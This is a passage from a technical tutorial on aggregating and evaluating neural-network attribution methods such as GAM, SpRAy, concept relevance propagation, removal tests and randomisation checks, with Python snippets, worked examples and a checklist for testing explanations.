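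Pooling heatmaps pixel by pixel rarely helps for images, because objects appear in different places. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises ships. The network relies on the wheelhouse in some pictures and on the sails or the bow in others, but the average heatmap only highlights the centre of the image.

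Pooling over meaningful regions is more useful. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages attributions over labelled segments of the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues did something similar with networks learning to play the Atari game Breakout. They divided the mean relevance of the pixels in each game object by the mean relevance of the whole frame, and tracked this ratio during training. The paddle became more relevant as the network learned to hit the ball. Later, relevance moved to the corners of the playing field, where the network had learned to dig tunnels through the wall of bricks.

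### Global attribution mapping

Pooling requires the user to choose the groups in advance. Clustering finds them from the attributions themselves. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, introduced global attribution mapping (GAM), which works as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of each score and divide it by the total, so that every attribution sums to 1.
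2. Measure the distance between every pair of attributions by comparing how they rank the features.
3. Pick K attributions at random as medoids, the representatives of the groups, and assign every other attribution to the nearest one.
4. In each group, choose as the new medoid the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Repeat the assignment and this step until the groups settle.

The result is K medoids, each the attribution of a real input, along with the number of inputs each one represents. An earlier method, SP-LIME, also selects a few representative explanations but does not report how many inputs each one represents. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest choosing K with the silhouette score, which compares similarity within groups with similarity between them.

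They offer two distances between attributions a and b:

```
Kendall:   Σ w_i·w_j   over all pairs i, j that a and b rank in opposite orders
Spearman:  Σ_i w_i · (rank of i in a − rank of i in b)²
with w_i = a_i · b_i
```

The Spearman distance is faster to compute when there are many features. Either distance gives the most weight to disagreements about features that matter in both attributions.

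This weighting can give nearly opposite attributions a smaller distance than nearly identical ones. The Kendall distance between (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95) is 0.003, while the distance between (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) is 0.062, about 20 times as large. Two attributions that rank the features in the same order have a distance of zero, however much their scores differ.

Taking absolute values also removes the signs. On the small network, (−1, 6) becomes (0.14, 0.86) and (2, 8) becomes (0.2, 0.8). Both rank x2 first, so their distance is zero and GAM cannot separate them, although clustering the signed scores could.

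Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data in which only feature A predicts the class for half of the samples, and only feature B for the other half. They trained a network to 99% accuracy and explained 2,000 of its predictions with LIME. GAM divided these explanations into groups of 953 and 1,047. Feature A had 93% of the importance in one group, and feature B had 95% in the other. When they used IG on the same network, the groups had 610 and 1,390 members. These sizes varied greatly with the baseline, and no baseline was a natural choice. A result such as "feature A decides 30% of cases" may therefore depend as much on the baseline as on the model.

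The method gave steadier results on a network that identifies poisonous mushrooms. Odour and spore-print colour were among the most important features whether the scores came from LIME, IG or DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP. In a user study, 55 online workers saw a GAM chart without feature names and had to remove the three least important features of a credit model. In 94% of cases they picked the three that contained only noise. But when 55 credit-modelling professionals were asked to compare GAM with SP-LIME, they were almost evenly divided between the two methods and no preference.

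### Spectral relevance analysis and the horse classifier

GAM is for tables, where each column has a fixed meaning. For images, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heatmaps. They compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, and build a graph that connects each heatmap to those most similar to it. Spectral clustering then divides the graph into groups using the eigenvalues of its Laplacian matrix.

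If the graph consists of k separate groups, the k smallest eigenvalues are zero and the next one is larger. In practice the groups have a few links between them, so the first k eigenvalues are close to zero. A large gap after the k-th eigenvalue, called an eigengap, suggests k groups. In Python, the procedure needs only a few lines:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.sparse.csgraph import laplacian
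from sklearn.cluster import SpectralClustering
from sklearn.neighbors import kneighbors_graph

def strategies(maps, neighbours=10):
    # maps: one small, flattened heatmap per row
    maps = maps / np.abs(maps).sum(axis=1, keepdims=True)
    graph = kneighbors_graph(maps, neighbours)
    graph = 0.5 * (graph + graph.T)
    values = np.linalg.eigvalsh(laplacian(graph, normed=True).toarray())[:10]
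    k = int(np.argmax(np.diff(values))) + 1          # largest eigengap
    model = SpectralClustering(k, affinity="precomputed", random_state=0)
    return k, model.fit_predict(graph)
```

The best-known result concerns a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier was an older type of model based on Fisher vectors rather than a deep network, but LRP applies to it too. It recognised horses with excellent accuracy. SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the class "horse". In one group, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two, it lay on a source tag, a line of copyright text that appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures.

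Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by editing the images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the prediction of "horse", and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". They call such behaviour a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

A deep network that the researchers trained on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. But SpRAy found a different fault: the network had learned to use padding to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. Pictures of aeroplanes often have a plain blue background, which left a distinctive pattern in the padding. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this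 fault when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

SpRAy only groups the heatmaps, and a person still has to work out what each group means. The groups also depend on where the relevance lies. The tag produced two clusters for the same strategy because it appears in different positions in portrait and landscape pictures. Shrinking the heatmaps can also blur small cues. An edit like the Ferrari test is an essential last step because a cluster alone does not prove that a cue changes the prediction. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes a follow-up method, class artifact compensation, for reducing a trained model's reliance on such a cue.

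### Separating the channels

Heatmaps show where the relevant pixels are, but not what the network detects there. Relevance on a bird's head could come from its colour, its shape or the eye. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by restricting LRP's backward pass to chosen channels. A channel is the set of neurons in a convolutional layer that apply the same weights at different positions, so it often responds to one kind of pattern.

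Concept relevance propagation (CRP) runs LRP as usual down to the layer of interest, sets the relevance of all other channels there to zero, and continues to the input:

```
R_(i←k) = (a_i·w_ik / z_k) · m_k · R_k      m_k = 1 for chosen channels, 0 for the rest
```

On the small network, each hidden neuron can play the part of a channel. With the `propagate` function from the section on LRP, and R_h equal to (6, −1), the code is:

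```python
print(propagate(x, W1, R_h * torch.tensor([1., 0.])))    # h1 only: [2, 4]
print(propagate(x, W1, R_h * torch.tensor([0., 1.])))    # h2 only: [-3, 2]
```

The two results add up to the full explanation, (−1, 6). At the input (1, 4), h1 gives (2, 8) and h2 gives (0, 0) because it is off. The score x1 receives through h1 is 2 at both inputs, so the change of sign in x1's total score comes entirely from h2, which an average of the input scores could not show.

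Achtibat and colleagues find out what a channel detects by collecting the images in which it has the most relevance for a class. The more common approach is to collect the images that activate it most, but a channel can be active without affecting the prediction. In one example, four channels of VGG-16 responded to buttons. For the class "remote control", the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed.

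This search can start from one prediction and lead to a finding about the whole model. In a picture of a safe, much of the relevance lay on a watermark. Switching off the responsible channels showed that the watermark helped the prediction but did not decide it. The researchers then looked for other classes in which one of these channels was highly relevant, and found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The same channel helped the model recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it could damage legitimate predictions.

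Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people understand such explanations. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it. Online participants, 25 for each method, judged from the explanations whether the border had influenced a prediction:

| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89% | 73% |
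| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| IG | 54% | 50% |

Grad-CAM makes coarse heatmaps from a late layer of the network. The participants who saw IG did little better than guessing, yet reported the highest confidence. The test favours CRP because the participants knew which flaw to look for. A person searching for an unknown flaw would also have to interpret the channels, which do not always match concepts one to one, since several channels can share a concept.

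### Routes through several layers

CRP normally follows one channel or a chosen few. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, generalise it to any set of neurons in any layers. Their basic unit is a walk, which passes through one neuron in each layer. They scale the relevances of all walks to sum to 1. For the small network at (1, 2), the walks are:

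```
x1 → h1 → y:   2/5 =  0.4        x2 → h1 → y:   4/5 = 0.8
x1 → h2 → y:  −3/5 = −0.6        x2 → h2 → y:   2/5 = 0.4
```

The relevance scores of the walks through x1 add up to −0.2, which is x1's ordinary LRP score divided by the output. The scores of the walks through h1 add up to 1.2. The relevance of a pair of neurons in different layers is the sum of the scores of all walks that pass through both.

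To test these pair scores, Xiong and colleagues switched neurons off and computed

```
output − output without A − output without B + output without both
```

This quantity is zero if the effects of A and B add up. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the pair scores, but only 0.46 with the sum of the separate LRP relevances of A and B. For channels in VGG-16, the two correlations were 0.53 and almost 0, and for clusters of neurons they were 0.40 and 0.33. Separate relevances therefore miss much of the joint effect of neurons in different layers, though the gap is small for clusters. Each pair score concerns one prediction, so describing the whole model again requires averaging over predictions.

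In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) summarise a network's internal activity without using attributions. They record the activations in several layers for many inputs, cluster each layer's activations, and describe every input by its sequence of cluster numbers. In one test, they trained a network on images of cats and dogs after adding a red patch to most cats and a blue patch to most dogs. Three paths covered nearly all of 10,000 images. In the first, 4,576 of 4,578 images had blue patches, and in the second, 4,567 of 4,572 had red ones. The third had mixed colours and about as many cats as dogs. When the patch colours were random, the network's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%, so it had relied on them.

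A path keeps only part of the information in the activations. For a network that classifies hair colour, a model given only the paths could reproduce at most about 90% of the predictions. Large networks also have many paths. Kroeger and Bindschaedler found 28,712 paths across four layers of a transformer trained on ImageNet, and the 1,000 most common covered only 47% of the images. Clusters of activations show what a network represents, which may include things that do not affect its output. Testing whether they do requires LRP or an edit to the input.

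### When a surrogate tree serves better

A surrogate tree shows the conditions under which the model gives a certain answer, while averages and clusters show only which features matter. For a bank that wants to know which combinations of income and debt lead to a refusal, a tree with ten leaves is more useful than a ranking that puts income first.

Ibrahim and colleagues object that surrogates give a single explanation for the whole population and can miss non-linear interactions. A small tree can miss such interactions, but the objection about a single explanation is too strong, since each leaf describes its own group of inputs. For tabular data, a tree suits questions about rules, while attributions suit questions about how much each feature contributed. Trees work poorly for images and text, so attributions are the better choice there.

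A user can also combine the two by clustering the attributions and then training a small tree to predict the cluster from the input. On the small network with positive inputs, a tree that has the ratio x2/x1 as a feature needs only one split, at 3, to separate inputs where x1 has a negative score from those where its score is positive.

### Interactions and data outside the sample

A summary of separate scores can be identical for two models that work quite differently. Suppose each feature is either −1 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the baseline is (0, 0). IG gives these scores:

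| Input | Scores for F = x1·x2 | Scores for G = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

In both models, each feature's scores have a mean of 0, a mean absolute value of 0.5 and a range of 1. Yet each feature acts independently in G, while in F the effect of x1 reverses with the sign of x2. Plotting x1's scores against its values would reveal a difference, because x1 = 1 always scores 0.5 in G but can score 0.5 or −0.5 in F. For F, the plot would show that another feature affects x1's score, but not which one. A decision tree with four leaves can represent either model exactly.

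All these summaries also depend on the inputs used to compute them. If every input to the small network satisfied x2 < 3·x1, x1 would always have a negative score, and no average or cluster would show what happens when x2 exceeds 3·x1. Likewise, SpRAy could not have revealed the model's reliance on the copyright tag from photographs without tags. Cluster sizes also depend on the sample. If tagged pictures are rarer in use than in the dataset, the model will rely on the tag less often than the cluster's size suggests.

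A partial remedy is to detect inputs unlike those in the sample. Kroeger and Bindschaedler do this with a variant of their method that flags an input if its path was rare in the training data. On three image datasets, it wrongly accepted only 6% to 7% of unfamiliar images when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. They had also used one of the seven sources of unfamiliar images to choose the number of clusters, which may have improved the results slightly. A flag means that the summary may not apply to an input, but finding out how the model behaves on such inputs requires collecting them and explaining the model's predictions for them.

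## Testing an attribution when the right answer is unknown

An attribution can look convincing and still misrepresent the network. Nobody knows the correct scores for a real model, so researchers test attributions indirectly. They remove the features with the highest scores, scramble the network's weights or change the input slightly, and check whether the output or the scores respond as they should. Any of these tests can reject a sound attribution or accept a poor one.

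### Removing features

The deletion test removes features from the highest score to the lowest and records the model's output after each step. If the attribution is good, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty input, such as a blurred image, and restores features in the same order. A larger area is better here because it means the output rises quickly. Bach and colleagues used an early deletion test in 2015, and Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues added the insertion curve in 2018.

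The removal gap from the transformer tests compares the deletion curve with one that removes the least relevant features first. In code:

```python
import torch

def curve(f, x, scores, fill, steps, most_first):
    # x, scores and fill are flat tensors; f takes a batch
    z, values = x.clone(), [f(x[None]).item()]
    for chunk in scores.argsort(descending=most_first).chunk(steps):
        z[chunk] = fill[chunk]
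        values.append(f(z[None]).item())
    return torch.tensor(values)

def removal_gap(f, x, scores, fill, steps=50):
    least = curve(f, x, scores, fill, steps, most_first=False)
    most = curve(f, x, scores, fill, steps, most_first=True)
    return (least - most).mean().item()
```

On the small network at (1, 2), with zeros as the fill, the scores (−1, 6) rank x2 above x1. Replacing x2 first takes the output from 5 to −1 to 0, and replacing x1 first takes it from 5 to 4 to 0. The mean outputs are 1.33 and 3, so the gap is 1.67. Random scores have an average gap of zero, and an attribution that does no better has failed the test.

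The test uses only the order of the scores. On the small network, the attributions (−1, 6), (1, 6) and (0, 5) therefore all have the same gap, although x1 lowers the output according to the first, raises it according to the second and has no effect according to the third.

Ancona and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2017. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, their scores sum to the change in the output when all n are removed together. This is the same as completeness when n is the total number of features, and it requires each score to equal the leave-one-out effect when n = 1.

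No attribution can satisfy the property for every n on the small network. Removing x1 lowers the output by 1 and removing x2 lowers it by 6, so n = 1 requires the scores (1, 6). But removing both lowers the output by 5, so n = 2 requires scores that sum to 5 rather than 7. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient × input, IG, LRP with the ε rule, DeepLIFT and leave-one-out all fail for some n unless the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case all five give the same scores.

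A user can measure how closely an attribution satisfies the property. For each n, Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of n features and correlated the sum of their scores with the change in the output when those features were removed, averaging over about 1,000 inputs. Leave-one-out correlates perfectly at n = 1 by construction, but its correlation fell as the sets grew in every experiment. Ancona and colleagues recommend IG, DeepLIFT or LRP for measuring the joint effects of many features. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower the output.

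The better-performing ranking can change along a single deletion curve. In one example, a handwritten 0, IG gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit and leave-one-out did not. Removing the first few pixels lowered the output faster with the leave-one-out ranking, but after about 20 pixels the IG ranking had lowered it more. This happened because the middle pixels had little effect individually but mattered when many were removed together.

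Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns the same comparison into a squared error. Sarpong and Commey give the formula:

```
infidelity = average over changes I of ( Σ_i I_i·φ_i − [ F(x) − F(x − I) ] )²
```

φ_i is the score per unit of feature i, so I_i·φ_i is the feature's ordinary attribution when a change removes it completely. Suppose the three possible changes to the small network are removing x1, removing x2 and removing both. The IG scores (−1, 6) are wrong by 2 for the first change and right for the others, so their infidelity is 4/3. The leave-one-out scores (1, 6) are wrong by 2 for the third change only, so their infidelity is also 4/3. The scores (0.33, 5.33) have the lowest possible infidelity, 4/9, but are wrong for all three changes. Sarpong and Commey note that a least-squares fit gives the best scores for any chosen set of changes, so a method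 can do well on this metric simply by fitting it.

### The objection that edited inputs look unnatural

A photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike the training images. The network may react to the sharp edges of the patches instead of to the missing pixels. A steep deletion curve could then mean that the highest-ranked pixels are those whose removal makes the image strange.

*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 study by Richard Tomsett and colleagues that examined removal tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The results varied greatly from image to image, and so the ranking of the attribution methods depended on the image. Replacing the removed pixels with random values instead of the dataset's average also changed the results. Removing the most relevant pixels first should favour the same methods as removing the least relevant first,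 but the two tests agreed poorly.

More recent work also finds that scores depend on the fill, but that the ranking of methods is more stable. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. IG scored 0.138 when noise replaced the removed pixels, 0.160 with blur and 0.191 with black. The three methods they compared ranked in the same order with each fill. For text, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared two ways of removing words. It tested KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores by regression. Removing KernelSHAP's top words changed the probability by an average of 0.584 when a special mask token replaced them, compared with 0.658 the other way. Both ways, methods that test combinations of words outperformed leave-one-out and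 random scores.

One answer to the objection is to retrain. Sara Hooker and colleagues published ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019. It has four steps:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with a constant.
3. Train a new network on the edited images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test images, and repeat with other percentages.

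If a new network is trained on images with the highest-ranked pixels removed, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information, because the network has seen such gaps during training. On large image datasets, removing the pixels IG ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing randomly ranked pixels did.

That result counts less against IG than it seems, because ROAR tests the data more than the original network. Suppose two features are always equal and the network uses only the first. A correct attribution gives the first feature the whole score. When that feature is removed, the retrained network learns to use the second and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution fails the test. Nielsen and colleagues add that the retrained network can learn from patterns that the replacement itself creates, and that ROAR evaluates a method over a whole dataset instead of checking any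 one explanation. ROAR also requires a new training run for every method and every percentage of features removed.

A second approach is to replace the removed pixels more carefully. Yao Rong and colleagues showed in 2022 that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class even when the pixels are gone. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed area hard to recognise. ROAD needs no retraining, so it is more practical for testing an existing model. However, the neighbouring pixels can restore some of the information that the test was meant to remove.

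### Optimising the curve directly

If a deletion or insertion curve measures faithfulness, the obvious next step is to search for the scores with the best curve. Møller and colleagues did this in October 2026 with a method called Ra-NEM. They trained a second network, the masking network, to explain a classifier whose own weights stay fixed:

1. The masking network reads the classifier's internal activations for an image and gives every pixel a score.
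2. The program picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest with black, blur or noise.
3. Training adjusts the masking network to raise the classifier's probability for its original prediction.

Because k varies, this training raises the whole insertion curve. Choosing the top k pixels is not a smooth operation, so the program has to approximate the gradient in step 3.

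After training on 10,000 images, Møller and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 others with four classifiers. The score is again the insertion area minus the deletion area:

| Method | Score (higher is better) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.004 |
| RISE, which averages over random masks | 0.422 | 12.8 |
| IG | 0.374 | 0.092 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.294 | 0.008 |

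Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG-16. On ResNet50, blacking out 17% of the image in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change the predicted class, compared with 31% in IG's order.

The comparison favours Ra-NEM because its training used the same fills as the tests. A good curve also does not prove that the scores describe how the classifier reached its prediction. The masking network learns which pixels are enough to restore a class, and these may not be the ones that contributed most in the full image. Its scores only rank pixels, as Møller and colleagues say, so they cannot measure how much a pixel raised or lowered the output. The result is still a useful reference point for other methods, since it shows that a ranking can achieve an average well above IG's 0.374.

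### Randomising the network

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2018. It replaces the weights with random numbers, starting with the output layer and moving towards the input, and compares each new attribution with the original:

```python
import copy

def randomised(model):
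    model = copy.deepcopy(model)
    layers = [m for m in model.modules() if hasattr(m, "reset_parameters")]
    for layer in reversed(layers):       # output layer first
        layer.reset_parameters()
        yield model
```

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes two tests that don't require knowing the right attribution. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random values, and a heatmap that still looks the same afterwards has failed. Guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly reacted when the layers near the output were randomised. The second test trains a network on randomly shuffled labels and compares its attributions with those of a normal network.

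Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf explained in 2020 why some LRP rules behave similarly. Under the positive-only rule, the shares that a neuron passes to its inputs are never negative and sum to 1. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 60% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 40% to the second, and the second neuron does the reverse. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, the split five layers down is 50.016% to 49.984%. If it all starts at the second, the split is reversed, so the two heatmaps are almost identical even though the relevance started at different neurons.

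Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Each backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares, and the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, whose columns are all proportional. The later layers then affect only the total relevance, not how the heatmap distributes it. In their experiments, other modified backward rules behaved the same way, but DeepLIFT did not.

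The basic rule has the opposite problem. With shares of 300% and −200%, as at h2 in the small network, the difference between the two starting points grows fivefold in each layer. The heatmap then depends strongly on the later layers but is noisy.

A simple variant of the test keeps the weights fixed and changes the class being explained. Nielsen and colleagues compared seven methods this way and found that most of the maps, except those from Grad-CAM, were very similar across classes. Some similarity is legitimate when two classes share evidence, such as fur for both "cat" and "dog".

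Alexander Binder, Leander Weber and colleagues defended LRP in 2023 by showing that noisy, uninformative maps can easily score well on the randomisation test. For example, if half the variation in a map is noise that differs from one network to the next, two maps cannot have a correlation above 0.5 even if their meaningful parts are identical. They also pointed out that randomising the top layers leaves the activations below unchanged. Channels with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so some similarity between the maps is correct. They concluded that the test should not be used to rank methods.

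Anna Hedström and colleagues then proposed two repairs. The first averages each attribution map over several noisy copies of the input before comparing maps. The second randomises the whole network and checks whether the map becomes more complex, which avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel.

Recent results show that the original concern remains. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) randomised whole networks and measured the rank correlation between the absolute attribution scores before and after. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 had a correlation of 0.454, the highest of the methods tested. On VGG-16, the ε rule had a correlation of 0.341.

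The same paper treats LRP as a random walk from the output back to the input and compares the routes as well as the final heatmaps. Even where the heatmaps stayed similar, the routes changed almost as much as they would between two unrelated random networks. This suggests that LRP's calculation depends on the learned weights, but that adding up the routes at each pixel hides the difference from anyone who sees only the heatmap.

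IG did better in the tests by Møller and colleagues, where its correlation after randomisation was only 0.016. But Nielsen and colleagues warn that the input can dominate IG's maps. With a black baseline, dark pixels score close to zero before and after randomisation. Absolute scores preserve this shared pattern, but random signs cancel it in signed scores, so results for both are worth reporting.

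### Shifts, noise and manipulated heatmaps

Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues proposed a test in 2017 that adds a constant to every input and adjusts the first layer's biases to compensate. The network's predictions stay the same, so the attributions should too. Adding 1 to both features of the small network turns the input (1, 2) into (2, 3) and the neurons into ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) and ReLU(3·x1 − x2 − 2):

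| Method | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, or LRP's basic rule with a share for biases | −1, 6 | −2, 9 |
| IG, baseline kept at (0, 0) | −1, 6 | 0.4, 4.6 |
| IG, baseline moved to (1, 1) | −1, 6 | −1, 6 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | 1.67, 3.33 | 2, 3 |

IG fails the test only if the baseline is not shifted along with the inputs. After the shift, a baseline of (0, 0) corresponds to (−1, −1) in the old units, so the scores are relative to a different baseline. LRP's pixel rule likewise passes if the user shifts its limits along with the pixels. The test is therefore most useful for finding preprocessing mistakes, such as a baseline that is no longer black.

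A related test checks implementation invariance by changing the weights without changing the function. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, did this by rescaling the weights inside attention layers. The rescaling changed the rankings of attention heads by the gradients of their weights, but it cannot affect IG.

Max-sensitivity measures stability under noise. It is the largest shift from the comparison of IG variants, divided by the size of the original scores. *Playing the Network Backward* used 50 noisy copies per image:

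| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.17 | 1.25 | 0.49 |
| LRP, γ rule | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

A value above 1 means that the change was larger than the original map. The αβ rule was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its maps also changed least when the weights were randomized. A low value can therefore mean that a map is insensitive to the model as well as to the input. Sarpong and Commey note that smoothing an attribution lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen its infidelity. The test can also penalize a faithful attribution, because the network's own behaviour may change abruptly near the input and the attribution should then change with it.

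*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan et al., 2026) combines several kinds of stability into the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). It measures how attributions respond to changes that include input noise, duplicated features, and successive training checkpoints and points in time. For each kind of change, it computes the drift, which is the average distance between the old and new attributions, and converts it to a score of 1/(1 + drift). On CIFAR-10, IG scored 0.99 for noise and for checkpoints, but 0.81 for duplicated features.

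The index cannot identify a good explanation by itself, because an explanation that never changes scores a perfect 1, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge. Their own dependence-based method, MCIR, has zero drift by construction. Random scores beat IG for stability over time on all three of their time-series datasets, by 0.99 to 0.51 for Norwegian electricity demand. Sengupta and colleagues therefore recommend combining the index with a measure of usefulness, such as how well a simple model predicts from the top-ranked features.

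Deliberate manipulation is harder to detect than noise. Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2019 that tiny changes to an image can alter its heatmap without changing the prediction. Researchers later traced this weakness to sharp bends in the network's function and proposed replacing each ReLU with the smoother softplus when computing explanations.

The owner of a model can also manipulate the weights. Christopher Anders and colleagues proved in 2020 that for any classifier there is another that behaves the same on the data but produces almost any explanation its maker wants. Suppose all real inputs to the small network satisfy x2 = 2·x1, as (1, 2) does. Adding 3·(2·x1 − x2) to the output doesn't change it for these inputs, because the added term is zero. But the gradient at (1, 2) changes from (−1, 3) to (5, 0). Gradient × input and IG with a zero baseline both now return (5, 0) instead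 of (−1, 6), and completeness still holds.

A removal test would not expose the change, because removing x1 from the altered network lowers the output by 7 and removing x2 has no effect, which agrees with the new scores. The test and the attributions both depend on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. An auditor who suspects manipulation should therefore make only edits that produce realistic inputs, which here means changing x1 and x2 together.

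### How tuning to a metric picks the winner

LRP has many possible settings, and the choice among them can decide a comparison. *Playing the Network Backward*, from May 2026, tried 2,021 configurations of various methods on 50 photographs and tested the selected ones on 565 others. For each tunable method, it selected one configuration for locating the object and another for the removal tests. These are some of the results for ResNet-50:

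| Method | Share of relevance on the object | Highest score on the object | Average logit during removal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε = 0.5 | 0.603 | 78% | 5.14 |
| LRP, ε = 2 | 0.637 | 70% | 4.91 |
| LRP, γ = 2 | 0.711 | 84% | 4.53 |
| LRP, γ = 0.5 | 0.700 | 83% | 4.43 |
| IG, 100 steps | 0.510 | 64% | 5.83 |
| LIME | 0.553 | 93% | 5.99 |

The rows with γ use the pixel rule in the first layer, the γ rule in the convolutional layers, and the ε rule with ε = 0.5 in the final layers. The last column covers removing the first 20% of the image.

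Raising ε from 0.5 to 2 improves two of the measures and worsens the third. Lowering γ from 2 to 0.5 improves the removal measure but slightly worsens both location measures. LIME is the best of these methods in one column and the worst in another.

LIME's 93% is partly due to how the metric treats ties. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so its highest score typically covers about 1,100 pixels, and the metric counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. On VGG-16, LIME scored 97% and the ε rule scored 83%. When the researchers instead drew one pixel at random from each method's top region, LIME fell to 82.6%, just below the ε rule's 83.2%.

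The criterion used to choose settings can also reverse the ranking of two LRP rules. On VGG-16, with settings chosen for locating the object, the average logit during removal was 8.61 for the ε rule and 10.07 for the γ rule. With settings chosen for removal, it was 8.17 for the ε rule and 7.89 for the γ rule. Lower is better, so a paper that reported only the first comparison would recommend the ε rule, even though the γ rule is slightly ahead in the second.

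Trying more settings also makes a method more likely to score well by chance. If 30 settings were equally good and their measured scores differed only by independent errors, the best one would on average appear about two standard errors better than it is. Testing on new images, as this benchmark did, removes that advantage, but methods with more adjustable settings can still fit the metric more closely. On ResNet-50, the benchmark included 544 configurations of its own new method, 30 of the γ rule, four of IG and one of LIME.

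Tuning an attribution method for one metric can make others worse. On ViT-B/16, tuning the new method for location raised the share of relevance on the object from 0.509 to 0.711. It also raised two measures that should be low, the largest shift under noise (from 0.17 to 0.73) and the average logit during removal (from 6.97 to 7.48).

Scoring a heatmap against the object's outline also requires assuming that the network should rely on the object. A correct heatmap for the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag would score badly. Sarpong and Commey cite Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An outline-based score measures plausibility unless there is other evidence that the network relies on the object.

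Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used a removal test to choose a method for their single-cell models. This is reasonable if the goal is to rank features for removal, but the same test then can't serve as independent evidence that the chosen method is faithful.

### A minimal protocol

The following checks need no retraining and suit most image, text and table models:

1. Write down the output to explain, the candidate methods and settings, and the tests before looking at any heatmaps. Choose settings on one set of inputs and report results on another.
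2. Check completeness for IG and conservation for LRP, and repeat IG with twice as many steps.
3. Run a removal test on at least 100 inputs, in both orders and with two different fills. Include random scores and gradient × input as references. If the better method depends on the fill, report a tie.
4. If the size of the scores matters, also correlate sums of scores with output changes for random sets of features, using several set sizes.
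5. Randomise the output layer, then the whole network, and compare signed and absolute scores. Repeat the original explanation for a different class. If the heatmap barely changes, do not use it to explain why the network chose one class over another.
6. Add noise too small to change the prediction, and report how much the scores move together with how much the output moves. For LIME, whose scores also vary between runs, repeat the unperturbed explanation with several seeds first.
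7. Before claiming that the network relies on a particular cue, confirm it by editing realistic inputs, as in the Ferrari test.
8. Report every configuration tried, including those that did badly.

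## Tests with a known answer, and what they found

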